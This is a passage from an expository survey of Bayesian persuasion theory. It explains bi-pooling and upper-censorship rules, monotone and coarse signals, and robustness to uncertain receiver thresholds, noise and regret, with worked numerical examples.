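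Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026), in a survey also called *Extreme Points and Majorization*, give a shorter proof that uses the curves directly. At the ends of an interval, the signal's curve must leave and rejoin the full-information curve along its tangents. Between the two tangents, an extreme curve can have at most one more straight piece, so it has at most three pieces and two kinks. Each kink is at a posterior mean. At J = 0.16, the curve is flat up to 0.3, has a slope of 0.5 from 0.3 to 0.7, and has a slope of 1 after that. In the basic problem, the two tangents meet at 0.7, so there is no middle piece and only one kink.

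At least one optimal distribution has this form, but others may not. For example, when v is flat below 0.4, the sender can also sort the low offers into three or more bands and get the same payoff.

The class of bi-pooling distributions cannot be narrowed further. Arieli and colleagues show that each one is the only optimum for some continuous payoff. To build that payoff, they take a convex function that is straight over each interval and strictly convex elsewhere, then choose a payoff that equals this function at the desired means and is lower at all others. In their simplest example, the payoff is 0 at means of 1/3 and 2/3 and negative at every other mean. Under a uniform prior, the sender can earn 0 by producing exactly those two means, but a rule that only pools or reveals intervals cannot produce both.

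A sender who faces extra requirements, such as giving the receiver some minimum average gain, may need more than two means in the best distribution. The 2026 survey reports Afshin Nikzad's result that each additional linear constraint adds at most one jump to the extreme points.

### From payoff shape to disclosure rule

No formula turns a payoff function directly into the best rule. In some related problems, such as auction design, the solution comes from the lowest concave function above the payoff, which always exists. Here the sender needs a convex function above the payoff, and, as Kleiner and colleagues explain, there is in general no lowest one. In the running example, the straight line 1.43x and the kinked function max(0, (x − 0.4)/0.3) are both convex and above v, but the line is lower near 1 and the kinked function is lower near 0. Which one has the smaller average depends on the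 prior. Under the uniform prior, the kinked function averages 0.6 and the line 0.714. If half of all offers are worth 0 and half are worth 1, the line still averages 0.714, but the kinked function averages 1.

The practical method is therefore to guess a rule and check whether it is optimal. A price function can be used for this check whether or not the payoff has a jump. The 2021 article by Kleiner and colleagues gives exact conditions for a particular bi-pooling rule to be optimal, but it assumes that the slope of the payoff is continuous, which rules out a jump.

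Arieli and colleagues limit the possible guesses by proving that if v consists of n pieces, each convex or concave, there is a price function with at most 2n pieces. Each piece of the price function either coincides with v, touches it at the mean of a pool, or touches it at a feasible pair of means. They suggest looking first for lines that touch v twice, since there are usually few of them. One of their examples has seven pieces and only three such lines, and they rule out two because the means are too far apart.

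For a payoff that jumps at r, with a prior mean below r, the search can go in this order:

1. Look for a straight line that passes through v at the prior mean and is never below v. If there is one, disclose nothing. This covers the small jumps in the concave case.
2. If there is no such line, find the cutoff ω* at which the states above it average r. Draw a line from the cutoff to the top of the jump and extend it to the highest state. If v is never above the extended line, pool everything above ω* at r.
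3. If v does rise above it, raise the cutoff. Then either let the pool's mean rise above r (when v is straight or concave there) or take the highest states out of the pool and reveal them (when v is convex).
4. Below the cutoff, reveal the states if v is convex and pool them if it is concave. If v is straight, either will do. (When the sender is unsure of r, the jump can become a smooth S-shaped rise, and Kolotilin and colleagues show that upper censorship is then optimal.)
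5. Compare the slopes of the price function on the two sides of the cutoff. If it is steeper on the left, it is not convex and the rule is wrong. At J = 0.16, the slope is 1 below 0.4 and 0.7 above it. In that case, drop the cutoff, draw a line from the top of the jump that touches v somewhere below r, and use the two points of contact as the means.
6. Check that a signal can produce the proposed means, and that the average of the price function under the prior equals the sender's payoff. If either check fails, go back and try a different set of intervals.

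## Writing the rule as an actual signal

The search procedure produces a set of posterior means and their probabilities, but the sender still has to decide which message to send in each state. In the running example, he says "accept" when the offer is worth at least 0.4 and "refuse" otherwise.

### Why a recommendation is enough

A receiver who knows the rule would draw the same conclusions if the sender replaced the worded messages with a green card and a red one. Thinking of messages as recommendations shows that the sender needs only one for each action the receiver can take. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) gives the general version for any finite number of actions, with the condition that each recommended action must be the receiver's best choice given the message.

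A sender who cares only about what the receiver does needs no more than one message per action. The seller who earned m² from a refusal also cared what the receiver thought of the offer, so he needed a separate message for every offer below 0.4.

### Splitting the marginal state

Under a uniform prior, the surplus runs out at a single value, which has probability zero, so it doesn't matter what the sender says about an offer worth exactly 0.4. With finitely many states, he usually has to split one of them at random, as in the investor example. Suppose that offers are worth 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and that the reservation value is 0.8. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the sender says "accept" in these three states. His problem is to

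maximize (a + b + c)/3

subject to 0.2c ≥ 0.3b + 0.8a, with a, b and c all between 0 and 1.

The inequality requires the surplus from offers worth 1 to cover the shortfall on the others. As before, "refuse" needs no constraint of its own. This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are linear. When the receiver has two actions, the greedy procedure from the basic problem solves it. The sender says "accept" in every state at or above r and works downwards until the surplus runs out. If the remaining surplus covers only part of a state, he says "accept" there with a probability equal to that surplus divided by the amount the whole state would use.

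Here the offers worth 1 create a surplus of 0.2/3 = 0.067. Including every offer worth 0.5 would use 0.3/3 = 0.1, so the sender says "accept" for only two-thirds of them. Out of nine offers, he recommends the three worth 1 and two of the three worth 0.5. These five average 4/5 = 0.8, so the receiver accepts 5/9 of all offers. The price function that is 0 up to 0.5 and then rises linearly through 1 at 0.8 confirms that this is the maximum, because its values in the three states are 0, 0 and 1.67, which average 5/9.

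The sender needs to randomize in at most one state, by the same swapping argument as in the basic problem. When the receiver has more than two actions, the program has one probability for each state-action pair, and the sender generally needs a numerical solver.

### Doing without randomization

If the sender cannot randomize, he has to leave out all the offers worth 0.5, and the probability of acceptance drops from 5/9 to 1/3. Recommending all of them would be worse, because the average value of a recommended offer would fall to 0.75 and the receiver would refuse everything. In general, leaving out the marginal state lowers the probability of acceptance by less than that state's probability, so the loss is small when no state is very likely.

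The receiver must also not see the outcome of the randomization. Suppose the sender uses a serial number that she can read to decide whether to recommend offers worth 0.5. Two-thirds of the time she knows that he is including them, so the average value of a recommended offer is 0.75 and she refuses. The rest of the time a recommended offer must be worth 1, so she accepts. In total, she accepts 1/9 of all offers.

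Randomization is also hard to check. In *Explainable Information Design* (2025), Chen, Lin and colleagues question how a sender could credibly commit to a rule that recommends a bad product 43 per cent of the time. A buyer who finds that a recommended product is bad cannot tell whether the sender followed the rule.

A sender who does not randomize may do best by recommending the worst offers and leaving out slightly better ones. Suppose offers are worth 0, 0.1 or 1 with probabilities of 12.5, 37.5 and 50 per cent, and r is again 0.8. Offers worth 1 create a surplus of 0.1. Including all the offers worth 0.1 would use far more than that, but including all the worthless ones uses exactly 0.1. The best rule without randomization therefore recommends the offers worth 0 and 1, and the receiver accepts 62.5 per cent of offers. She would accept 64.3 per cent with randomization, and 50 per cent if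 the sender recommended only the offers worth 1. Kolotilin, Li and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *On Monotone Persuasion*, give a similar example for a smooth payoff.

### Two ways to produce the means 0.3 and 0.7

When the payoff was concave below the threshold and the jump was 0.16, the best rule produced means of 0.3 and 0.7, each half the time. Under a uniform prior, the simplest way to get a mean of 0.3 with probability 0.5 is to send the low message for offers between 0.05 and 0.55, an interval of length 0.5 centred on 0.3, and the high message for all others. The high message then covers the 5 per cent of offers below 0.05, which average 0.025, and the 45 per cent above 0.55, which average 0.775, so their combined mean is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. Under this rule, the sender sends the high message for an offer worth 0.02 but the low message for one worth 0.5.

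He could instead send the high message for offers between 0.45 and 0.95, and the low message for offers below 0.45 or above 0.95. The mean offer for each message is the same as before. Arieli and colleagues prove that any bi-pooling distribution can be implemented this way, with one interval nested inside another.

They also prove that the sender can always avoid such reversals by randomizing. Offers below 0.6 average 0.3, so he can send the low message for a random five-sixths of them and the high message for everything else. The low message then has probability 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 and mean 0.3, so the high message has probability 0.5 and mean 0.7. An offer below 0.6 gets the high message one time in six, and an offer above 0.6 always gets it, so a better offer is never less likely to get it.

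| Value of offer | Chance of the high message, nested intervals | Chance of the high message, randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 0.58 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Kolotilin and colleagues describe how a government could use media outlets to send both kinds of signal. Each outlet endorses the government if the government's quality is above the outlet's standard. For the nested version, the government lets citizens learn only whether two outlets, with standards of 0.05 and 0.55, agree. They agree when its quality is below 0.05 or above 0.55. For the randomized version, the government allows a single outlet with a standard of 0.6 and, one time in six, forces that outlet to endorse it whatever its quality.

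### Why people object to rules that reward bad states

Chen and colleagues illustrate the nested kind of rule with a school whose students have grade averages spread evenly from 0 to 100. The better of two companies hires students whose expected average is at least 80, and the other hires those between 40 and 80. The school earns 1 for each student at the better company and 0.9 for each student at the other. Its best deterministic rule gives an A to students above 77.5 and to those below 2.5, and a B to everyone else. The A students average exactly 80 and the B students exactly 40, so the school earns 0.925 per student. Chen and colleagues do not expect any school to adopt this policy. Giving an A to everyone above 80 and a B to everyone else earns 0.92, only 0.005 less.

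Arieli and colleagues give two reasons such rules cause trouble when the rated parties can react. A bank may sue an agency that rates it below banks with riskier assets, and banks may take unnecessary risks to get a better rating. The second problem can make the signal useless. In the nested version of the running example, the owner of an offer worth 0.08 could get the high message by lowering its value to just under 0.05. If every owner of an offer between 0.05 and 0.1 did so, the average after the high message would fall to about 0.64, and the receiver would refuse everything. Under the randomized version, nobody gains by making an offer worse.

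### The best monotone signal

A regulator may be unable to randomize in a way that outsiders can verify, or to give weaker banks higher scores than stronger ones. Kolotilin and colleagues therefore study *monotone* signals, which never randomize and pool only intervals of states. For smooth payoffs, they solve two cases in which the best unrestricted signal may not be monotone.

When there are finitely many states and the payoff is S-shaped (convex, then concave), the best unrestricted signal is upper censorship with randomization at the cutoff state. The best monotone signal has the same cutoff state but puts it entirely inside or entirely outside the pool. Either choice may be better if the payoff is smooth. If the payoff jumps at r, as in the example with offers of 0, 0.5 and 1, the best monotone signal leaves the cutoff state out of the pool.

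In the other case, the state is continuous and the payoff is M-shaped (concave, then convex, then concave). The best monotone signal pools the lowest states together, pools the highest states together, and may reveal those in between. If the best unrestricted signal is a bi-pooling signal that no monotone signal can match, the best monotone signal either reveals only which side of a single cutoff the state is on or reveals nothing, and it yields a strictly lower payoff.

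In the example with means of 0.3 and 0.7, the payoff jumps where theirs has a convex stretch, but a short argument gives the same result. Under a monotone signal, the receiver accepts every offer above some cutoff, which must be at least 0.4 for the accepted offers to average 0.7. The payoff below r is concave, so the sender pools all the refused offers. The sender then only has to choose the cutoff, and 0.4 is the best choice unless the jump is small.

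| Jump J | Best unrestricted payoff | Best monotone signal | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.46 | Silence | 0.45 |
| 0.12 | 0.471 | Cutoff at 0.4 | 0.462 |
| 0.16 | 0.49 | Cutoff at 0.4 | 0.486 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 | Cutoff at 0.4 | 0.54 |

At J = 0.16, the monotone signal gives 99 per cent of the best payoff and 90 per cent of the best possible gain over silence. Silence gives a payoff of 0.45.

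Finding the best monotone signal can be harder than finding the best signal of any kind. A mixture of two monotone signals is usually not monotone, so the problem is not a linear program. A price function cannot be used to prove that a signal is the best monotone one if a better nonmonotone one exists. Chen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard in general when the number of messages is limited, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

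### How much a monotone rule can lose

Chen and colleagues also compare the best rule that divides the states into intervals with the best unrestricted signal that uses the same number of messages, assuming the sender's payoff is always between 0 and 1. For any continuous prior, the interval rule gives the sender at least half as much as the unrestricted signal, and for some payoff functions it gives barely more than half. The two do equally well if the payoff function is convex, concave or S-shaped.

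*No Extra Signals Needed* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) shows that, for a uniform prior, the guaranteed share is exactly one-half with two messages and two-thirds with three or more. Suppose the sender earns 1 at posterior means of 0.26 and 0.74 and nothing at any other mean. An unrestricted signal can produce just these two means and earn 1. A cutoff rule always produces means 0.5 apart, so it can produce only one of them. It earns at most 0.52, for example with a cutoff at 0.52. With a third message, the sender can earn 0.96, because the intervals from 0 to 0.52 and from 0.52 to 0.96 have means of 0.26 and 0.74.

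Extra messages do not always help. If the sender benefits only when the receiver's posterior mean is 1/3 or 2/3, he needs one interval centred on each value. The intervals cannot overlap, so their combined length is at most 2/3, however many messages he has.

### Too few messages

Limiting the number of messages does not reduce the seller's payoff in the basic problem, but it does when he earns m² from refusals. Pooling all the offers below 0.4 in one message then lowers his expected payoff by about 0.005 compared with revealing each one. Splitting them into two messages at 0.2 recovers three-quarters of that loss.

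Lyu, Suen and Zhang (2023), in *Coarse Information Design*, derive the best cutoffs for a convex payoff and a fixed number of messages. Each message's posterior mean is the average of the states in its interval. Each cutoff must be the average of the values between the two neighbouring posterior means, weighted by the curvature (second derivative) of the payoff, so that the sender is indifferent about which interval a state at the cutoff joins. With a uniform prior and constant curvature, as with m², the intervals are equal. If the payoff is instead m³ on [0, 1], its curvature rises with m, and the best cutoff for two messages moves from 0.5 to 0.577. The sender divides the range more finely where states are more likely or where his payoff curves more.

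The sender may also have too few messages when the receiver has several actions. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2026), Aybas and Turkel consider a loan officer who can investigate a borrower as thoroughly as she likes but must report the result in one of the bank's fixed grades. For any problem with finitely many states and a lowest possible payoff of 0, they prove that going from k messages to k + 1 raises the sender's best payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A third message can at most triple the payoff, and an eleventh can add at most 22 per cent.

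The proof starts from the best signal with k + 1 messages and merges two of them. The other messages still earn the same payoff. Averaged over all pairs, the two merged messages contribute at most a fraction 2/(k + 1) of the total payoff, so merging some pair loses at most that fraction.

Their lending example also shows that the value of an extra message need not decline steadily. Suppose there are four equally likely types of borrower, each suited to a different loan. The credit committee approves a loan only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that the borrower is the matching type, and the officer wants any loan approved. With two grades, she can give one to all borrowers of a single type and a few others, recommending the loan that suits that type, and 31 per cent of borrowers get a loan. With three grades, 62.5 per cent do. With four, she can reveal every borrower's type and all of them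 get a loan, so the fourth grade adds more than the third, and a fifth would add nothing.

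## When the threshold is uncertain or the receiver wavers at it

The best rule in the running example leaves the receiver with a posterior mean of exactly 0.7 whenever she accepts. If her reservation value turns out to be 0.701, she refuses everything and the sender earns nothing. He can protect himself by raising the cutoff, and how far he should raise it depends on what he knows about her.

### The price of a safety margin

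Under the uniform prior, aiming for a mean of 0.7 + ε raises the cutoff by 2ε and lowers the probability of acceptance by the same amount, so a margin of ε = 0.05 reduces it by ten percentage points.

For other priors, the cost per unit of margin is about

(1 − F(ω*)) / (r − ω*).

Raising the pool's mean from r to r + ε, for small ε, takes an extra ε of surplus on every accepted offer, and dropping an offer at the cutoff ω* frees r − ω* of surplus. The acceptance probability therefore falls by about ε times its original value, divided by r − ω*. With r = 0.7, the fall per unit of ε is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the uniform prior, 1.35 for the density 2(1 − ω) and 2.08 for the density 2ω.

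### A receiver who refuses when indifferent

The basic result assumes that an indifferent receiver accepts. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, drop this assumption and show that the sender's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval. The highest is the usual value, and the lowest is the most that he can get, or come arbitrarily close to getting, when the receiver breaks every tie against him.

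In the running example, the sender's highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs are both 0.6. Even if the receiver breaks ties against him, he can add a margin above the threshold and earn 0.6 − 2ε for any small ε > 0. The assumption about ties therefore doesn't change his equilibrium payoff.

A margin above the threshold does not always help. Lipnowski and colleagues change the courtroom example so that the judge can acquit or impose either a life sentence or the death penalty. The probability of guilt is 0.25, and the judge is indifferent between the two sentences however sure she is of guilt. The prosecutor values a life sentence at 1, an acquittal at 0 and the death penalty at −1. If the judge breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour, he makes her 50 per cent sure of guilt half the time and earns 0.5 on average. If she breaks them against him, he earns −0.5 on average from the same investigation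 and does best not to investigate. Stronger evidence cannot help him because she would still be indifferent between the sentences.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the sender can get arbitrarily close to the payoff he would earn if the receiver broke ties in his favour, provided each action is her only best choice at some belief. Almost all receiver preferences meet this condition. The sender shifts each belief slightly towards one at which she strictly prefers the action he wants, and his loss from doing so vanishes as the shift shrinks. In models where states and actions lie on a line, as in the running example, a prior without atoms is enough. The exception is when the receiver is indifferent even at the highest state. If half of all offers are worth 0, half are worth 1 and r = 1, even a receiver who is certain of getting 1 is indifferent, so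 the sender may earn 0.5 or nothing.

*Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky, 2026) connects ties to small errors about what the receiver wants. In its example, a job candidate is equally likely to be qualified or unqualified, and she chooses who will write her references. A rejection is worth 0 to her, a short contract 0.1 and a long contract 1. The recruiter wants to reject an unqualified candidate and is almost indifferent between the two contracts for a qualified one. If he is exactly indifferent and breaks the tie in her favor, full disclosure earns her 0.5. If he likes the long contract even slightly less, he never offers it, and she earns less than 0.1 whatever she discloses.

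When there are finitely many states and actions, four properties provably occur together: the sender's value survives unfavourable tie-breaking; it barely changes with small changes in the receiver's preferences; a sender who is slightly unsure of those preferences can get close to it by maximizing his worst-case payoff; and he can also get close to it by minimizing his worst-case regret. Almost all problems have all four.

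### A reservation value that the sender cannot see

Suppose now that the receiver knows her reservation value and the sender knows only its distribution, G. At a posterior mean of m she accepts if r ≤ m, so the sender's payoff function is

v(m) = G(m).

When r is uncertain, v rises gradually instead of jumping. If r is uniform on [0.65, 0.75], v is 0 up to 0.65, then climbs to 1 at 0.75 and stays there. If the sender pools the offers above 0.4, the pool's mean is 0.7, the average threshold, so the receiver accepts it half the time and he earns 0.3. If he pools only the offers above 0.5, the mean is 0.75, so she always accepts the pool and he earns 0.5. No signal does better, because the price function max(0, 4(x − 0.5)) is never below v and averages 0.5.

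| Range of r | Best mean to aim at | Cutoff | Payoff | Payoff when aiming at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 exactly | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Even slight uncertainty about the threshold halves the payoff from the basic rule. If the range is wider than in the last row, the sender does better by not trying to persuade the most demanding receivers. For example, if r lies between 0.5 and 0.9, a sender can pool the offers above 0.5, which have a mean of 0.75, and lose the receivers with thresholds above that mean.

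The receiver benefits from keeping her threshold private. When r is uniform on [0.65, 0.75], she accepts half the time and gains 0.05 on average when she does, compared with nothing when the sender knows r.

### Why a single peak leads to upper censorship

Kolotilin and colleagues show in *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion* that, for smooth v, upper censorship is optimal for every prior with a positive density if and only if v is S-shaped (convex, then concave). If the sender cares only about acceptance, v is G, so the condition is that the density of r has a single peak.

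To find the cutoff, let m* be the mean of the states above ω*. As in the test for an atom on the threshold, the sender weighs what he loses by dropping a state at ω* from the pool against the value of the surplus that this frees. At the best cutoff the two are equal:

v(m*) − v(ω*) = v′(m*)(m* − ω*).

On a graph, the line that touches v at m* also passes through v at ω*. (If no cutoff satisfies the equation, the sender does best to reveal everything or nothing.)

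The proof that no other signal does better uses a convex function p that equals v below ω* and follows the tangent line above it. Let x be the point between ω* and m* where v changes from convex to concave. Above x, v is concave, so it never rises above its tangent. Between ω* and x, v is convex, starts on the line and ends on or below it, so it never rises above the line. Therefore p is never below v, and its slope can only increase at ω*. The average of p under the prior is v over the revealed states plus v(m*) times the probability of the pool, which equals the sender's payoff from upper censorship. So p is a price function. Kolotilin and colleagues describe it as the payoff of a risk-loving third party, who would want full disclosure and would get the same payoff from it as the sender gets from censorship.

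The converse holds because a payoff that is not S-shaped is concave and then convex over some interval. If nearly all of the prior lies in that interval, the sender should pool the low states and reveal the high ones.

Upper censorship can fail to be optimal when r has two peaks, even under a uniform prior. Suppose r is 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The best upper censorship gives the sender a payoff of 0.4, either by pooling above 0.2 and persuading only the less demanding receiver or by pooling above 0.6 and persuading both. The sender can get 0.45 by splitting the offers above 0.4 between two messages with means of 0.6 and 0.8, each sent 30 per cent of the time. He sends the lower message for a random three-quarters of the offers between 0.4 and 0.8, and the higher one for everything else above 0.4. This policy is optimal, which can be proved using the straight line through (0.4,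 0), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.8, 1).

The sender always aims above x, the most common value of the threshold r, because x lies below m*. If the density of r is symmetric and tightly concentrated, he aims only slightly above x. Aiming at x or lower would then cut the probability that the receiver accepts the pool to a half or less.

Kolotilin and colleagues also show that the sender reveals less when his payoff function becomes more risk-averse (a concave transformation of the old one) or shifts to the left. In terms of r, this means that lower thresholds become relatively more likely across the whole range, or that every threshold falls by the same amount. If r is uniform on [0.55, 0.65] instead of [0.65, 0.75], he pools the offers above 0.3 rather than those above 0.5. In their application to the media, r is a citizen's ideological resistance to the government, and the government censors more outlets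 when r shifts in its favour.

A sender may also care about the receiver's welfare. If he earns 1 + ρ(ω − r) when she accepts, upper censorship is optimal for every prior and every ρ if and only if the logarithm of the density of r is concave. This condition is stricter than having one peak. The sender discloses less as ρ falls. In the borderline case of an exponential density, proportional to e^(−λr), he reveals everything if ρ is above λ and nothing if ρ is below it.

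### Receivers who make mistakes

A receiver may also waver because she misjudges which option is better. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, model this with quantal response, in which the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its advantage. For an offer with a posterior mean of m, she accepts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(m − r))).

When β is 0, the receiver accepts half the time regardless of the offer, and as β grows her choices approach those of a fully rational receiver. At β = 20, she accepts 27 per cent of the time when she expects an offer to be 0.05 worse than her outside option.

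For the sender, this curve is equivalent to the distribution of a private threshold with a single peak at r. Feng and colleagues prove that upper censorship is still optimal if the sender cares only about acceptance, and that he reveals more to a less rational receiver. The tangent condition gives these results in the running example.

| β | Best cutoff | Mean of the pool | Best payoff | Payoff with a cutoff of 0.4 |
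|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.465 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 0.498 | 0.749 | 0.462 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 0.535 | 0.768 | 0.371 | 0.3 |

Under the old cutoff of 0.4, the pool's mean is exactly 0.7 and the receiver accepts it half the time. At β = 100, a margin of 0.032 above the threshold shrinks the pool from 60 to 53.5 per cent of offers but raises the probability that she accepts it to 96 per cent.

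Feng and colleagues prove that a sender who knows nothing about β can use the upper censorship designed for a rational receiver and always earn at least half of the best payoff. They cannot guarantee more than half because, in the table, the best payoff approaches 0.6 as β grows, while the rational-receiver cutoff earns 0.3 at every finite β.

With a rational receiver, the sender earns the same whether he reveals the refused offers or pools them. With a noisy receiver he should reveal them, because she sometimes accepts a poor offer and her probability of accepting is convex below r. At β = 20 revealing them adds less than 0.002 to his payoff, but Feng and colleagues show that the advantage over pooling can grow in proportion to the number of states. Suppose there are ten kinds of poor offer, each a tenth as common as the kind just worse than it and ten times as likely to be accepted when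 revealed. Each kind then brings in the same number of acceptances. If the sender pools several kinds, their average is close to the worst kind, which is the most common, so with only two messages he earns less than three-tenths of what he gets by revealing every kind.

If the sender's gain from acceptance varies with the state, censorship may no longer be optimal. No signal guarantees a sender who does not know β any fixed share of the best payoff.

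### Receivers who must pay attention

Under the basic rule the receiver gains nothing from the message, so she has no reason to read it if reading takes any effort. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies a receiver who sees the signal and then chooses how likely she is to observe its message, where a higher probability takes more effort. If she doesn't observe it, she acts on the prior.

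A signal's value to the receiver is the height of its curve at r minus the height of the no-information curve there. For the crude rule, which reveals only whether the offer is above 0.5, this is 0.225 − 0.2 = 0.025. For the basic rule it is 0, because the two curves meet at r = 0.7.

If the sender knows r and the cost of full attention, he can subtract that cost from his budget of 0.045 and use the rest on offers below 0.7. A cost of 0.01 leaves 0.035, which covers offers down to 0.435, so the receiver pays attention and accepts 56.5 per cent of offers. At a cost of 0.02, she accepts 52.4 per cent. At 0.045, he has to reveal whether the offer is above 0.7, and at any higher cost no signal is worth her attention.

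In Dall'Ara's model, the receiver privately knows both his threshold and his cost of paying attention. Receivers with very high or very low thresholds ignore the signal because it is unlikely to change their decision. Those who pay attention have thresholds in an interval around the prior mean. Because attention depends on the whole signal, the sender's payoff is no longer an average of some function of the posterior mean, so the usual price-function proof does not apply. Dall'Ara shows with a different proof that upper censorship is still optimal if the distribution of thresholds has a single peak. When every receiver has the same small cost, proportional to attention, the sender discloses more than he would if attention were free.

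Some senders value attention for its own sake, such as a government that earns advertising revenue from the media it controls. Dall'Ara finds that such a sender may need two pools when the distribution of thresholds peaks above the prior mean. The sender reveals the low states, then sends one message for a middle interval and another for the top interval. The extra cutoff lets the sender adjust how many people pay attention separately from what they do afterwards.

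### A receiver with a different prior

The sender can also be wrong about the receiver's beliefs. Suppose his prior is uniform but hers has density 2(1 − ω), which puts more weight on low values. Under her prior, the offers above 0.4 average only 0.6, so she refuses them all. He has to raise the cutoff to 0.55, and under his prior she then accepts 45 per cent of offers.

Alonso and Câmara show that when the two priors are known, each belief of the receiver corresponds to exactly one belief of the sender, whatever the signal. Multiplying the sender's probability for each state by the ratio of the receiver's prior to his, then rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the receiver's belief. The sender can therefore treat disagreement as a difference in what acceptance is worth to him in each state. In the knapsack problem, the gain from a state becomes the sender's prior density divided by the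 receiver's.

This can make the cutoff rule suboptimal. Suppose her density is 2ω, so she thinks offers near 0 are very unlikely. Including them in the accepted pool barely lowers the value she expects from accepting, though he expects them to be as common as any others. His best signal reveals only whether the offer is between about 0.28 and 0.42, and she refuses only the offers in that range. He expects her to accept 86 per cent of offers, compared with 75 per cent under the best cutoff rule. Both figures assume that he knows her prior.

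### A sender with no distribution for the threshold

A sender who can't put probabilities on r could aim for the best guaranteed payoff. If he knows that r is between 0.65 and 0.75, he designs the signal for 0.75 and guarantees himself a payoff of 0.5. Without any bounds on r, the worst case is a receiver who never accepts, and all signals do equally badly against her.

Babichenko and colleagues use regret instead, which is the difference between what the sender would earn if he knew the receiver's preferences and what he actually earns. In the running example, let x be the best cutoff for the true threshold (0.4 if r is 0.7), and let y be the cutoff he uses. If y is at least x, she accepts the pooled states and his regret is y − x. If y is below x, she refuses everything and his regret is 1 − x. The fixed cutoff that minimizes his maximum regret is 0.5, which keeps his regret to at most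 0.5.

He can reduce this by drawing y at random from 0 to 1 − 1/e, or 0.632, with density 1/(1 − y), and telling the receiver both y and whether the offer is above it. Against a receiver whose best cutoff is x, he earns

∫ (1 − y) × 1/(1 − y) dy from x to 0.632 = 0.632 − x.

With full knowledge the sender would earn 1 − x, so his regret is 1/e, or 0.368, for every x up to 0.632. For higher x he earns nothing, but his regret is below 0.368 because he could have earned less than that. Babichenko and colleagues prove that no signal has a lower maximum regret under a continuous prior. The same bound holds for any number of states, as long as the sender knows that the receiver prefers higher states. It is slightly lower if the best state has a probability above 1/e.

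This protection lowers the sender's payoff from a receiver with r = 0.7 from 0.6 to 0.232. Some knowledge of r helps a great deal. If r is between 0.65 and 0.75, the sender can use a cutoff of 0.5 two-thirds of the time and otherwise draw one between 0.3 and 0.5 with the same density. His maximum regret is then 0.168, compared with 0.2 if he always uses 0.5. But his guaranteed payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.33, so randomizing is better for limiting regret and always using 0.5 is better for the guaranteed payoff.

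A sender who doesn't know which states the receiver likes can do little. Babichenko and colleagues prove that with n states his regret is at least 1 − 2/√n, which is 0.8 for 100 states. In their construction, most states are mildly unattractive to the receiver, one is excellent and several are terrible. If the sender knew which were which, he could pool the excellent state with all the mildly unattractive ones. Because he doesn't, almost any pool he chooses either contains a terrible state or lacks the excellent one.

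*Persuasion without Priors* (2022) also minimizes worst-case regret, for a sender who makes no assumptions about the distribution of states, the receiver's prior or her utility.

A sender who doesn't know the distribution of the state can learn something about it from past decisions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a sender who sees how earlier receivers acted but not the signals they acted on. Suppose that a judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 has convicted 40 per cent of defendants. At least half of those convicted must have been guilty, so at least 20 per cent of all defendants are. A prosecutor can then use a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones. The judge will convict on that result, so the prosecutor is sure of a conviction rate of at least 40 per cent. If earlier prosecutors disclosed everything, 40 per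 cent of defendants are guilty and the test gives a conviction rate of 55 per cent.

The sender could also learn by trial and error. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) considers a sender who initially knows neither the prior nor the receiver's utility and faces a receiver in each of T rounds. For any learning algorithm, there are problems in which total regret grows at least exponentially with the number of states, and others in which it grows at least in proportion to √T. A single unknown threshold r is much easier to learn when the prior is known, because each response to an "accept" message shows whether r is above or below the posterior mean that the message produced.

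### Information from someone else

All these senders assume that the receiver learns about the offer only from them. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, consider a sender who fears that the receiver will learn more after his message. In the courtroom example, the incriminating result g goes to 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. If a witness then proves the guilt of one of them, each of the other 59 is more likely innocent than guilty, and the judge convicts one person instead of 60.

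Dworczak and Pavan have the sender choose a signal in two steps. He first keeps only the signals with the best guaranteed payoff when a hostile third party, who sees his message, can reveal anything more and break ties against him. Among these he picks the one that does best if his original view is correct. In the courtroom example, only full disclosure survives. When a buyer faces a fixed price, the seller must separate every state worth more than the price from every state worth no more.

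In the running example, a third party who wants the receiver to refuse solves the sender's knapsack problem in reverse. He reveals the best offers, which have the most surplus, until the remaining pool averages just under 0.7. If the sender pools the offers above c, the third party reveals those above 1.4 − c, and the receiver accepts only those.

| Cutoff c | Acceptance if nobody else speaks | Acceptance in the worst case |
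|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A margin therefore gives only partial protection. Each percentage point of acceptance the sender gives up raises his guarantee by one point, so among these rules a sender who maximizes a weighted average of the two columns should choose 0.7 if he puts more than half the weight on the worst case and 0.4 if he puts less. Dworczak and Pavan prove more generally that, under mild conditions, maximizing a weighted average selects the same signals as their two steps once the weight on the worst case is large enough. *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) builds on their model and represents the preferences of a sender who expects ties to go against him.

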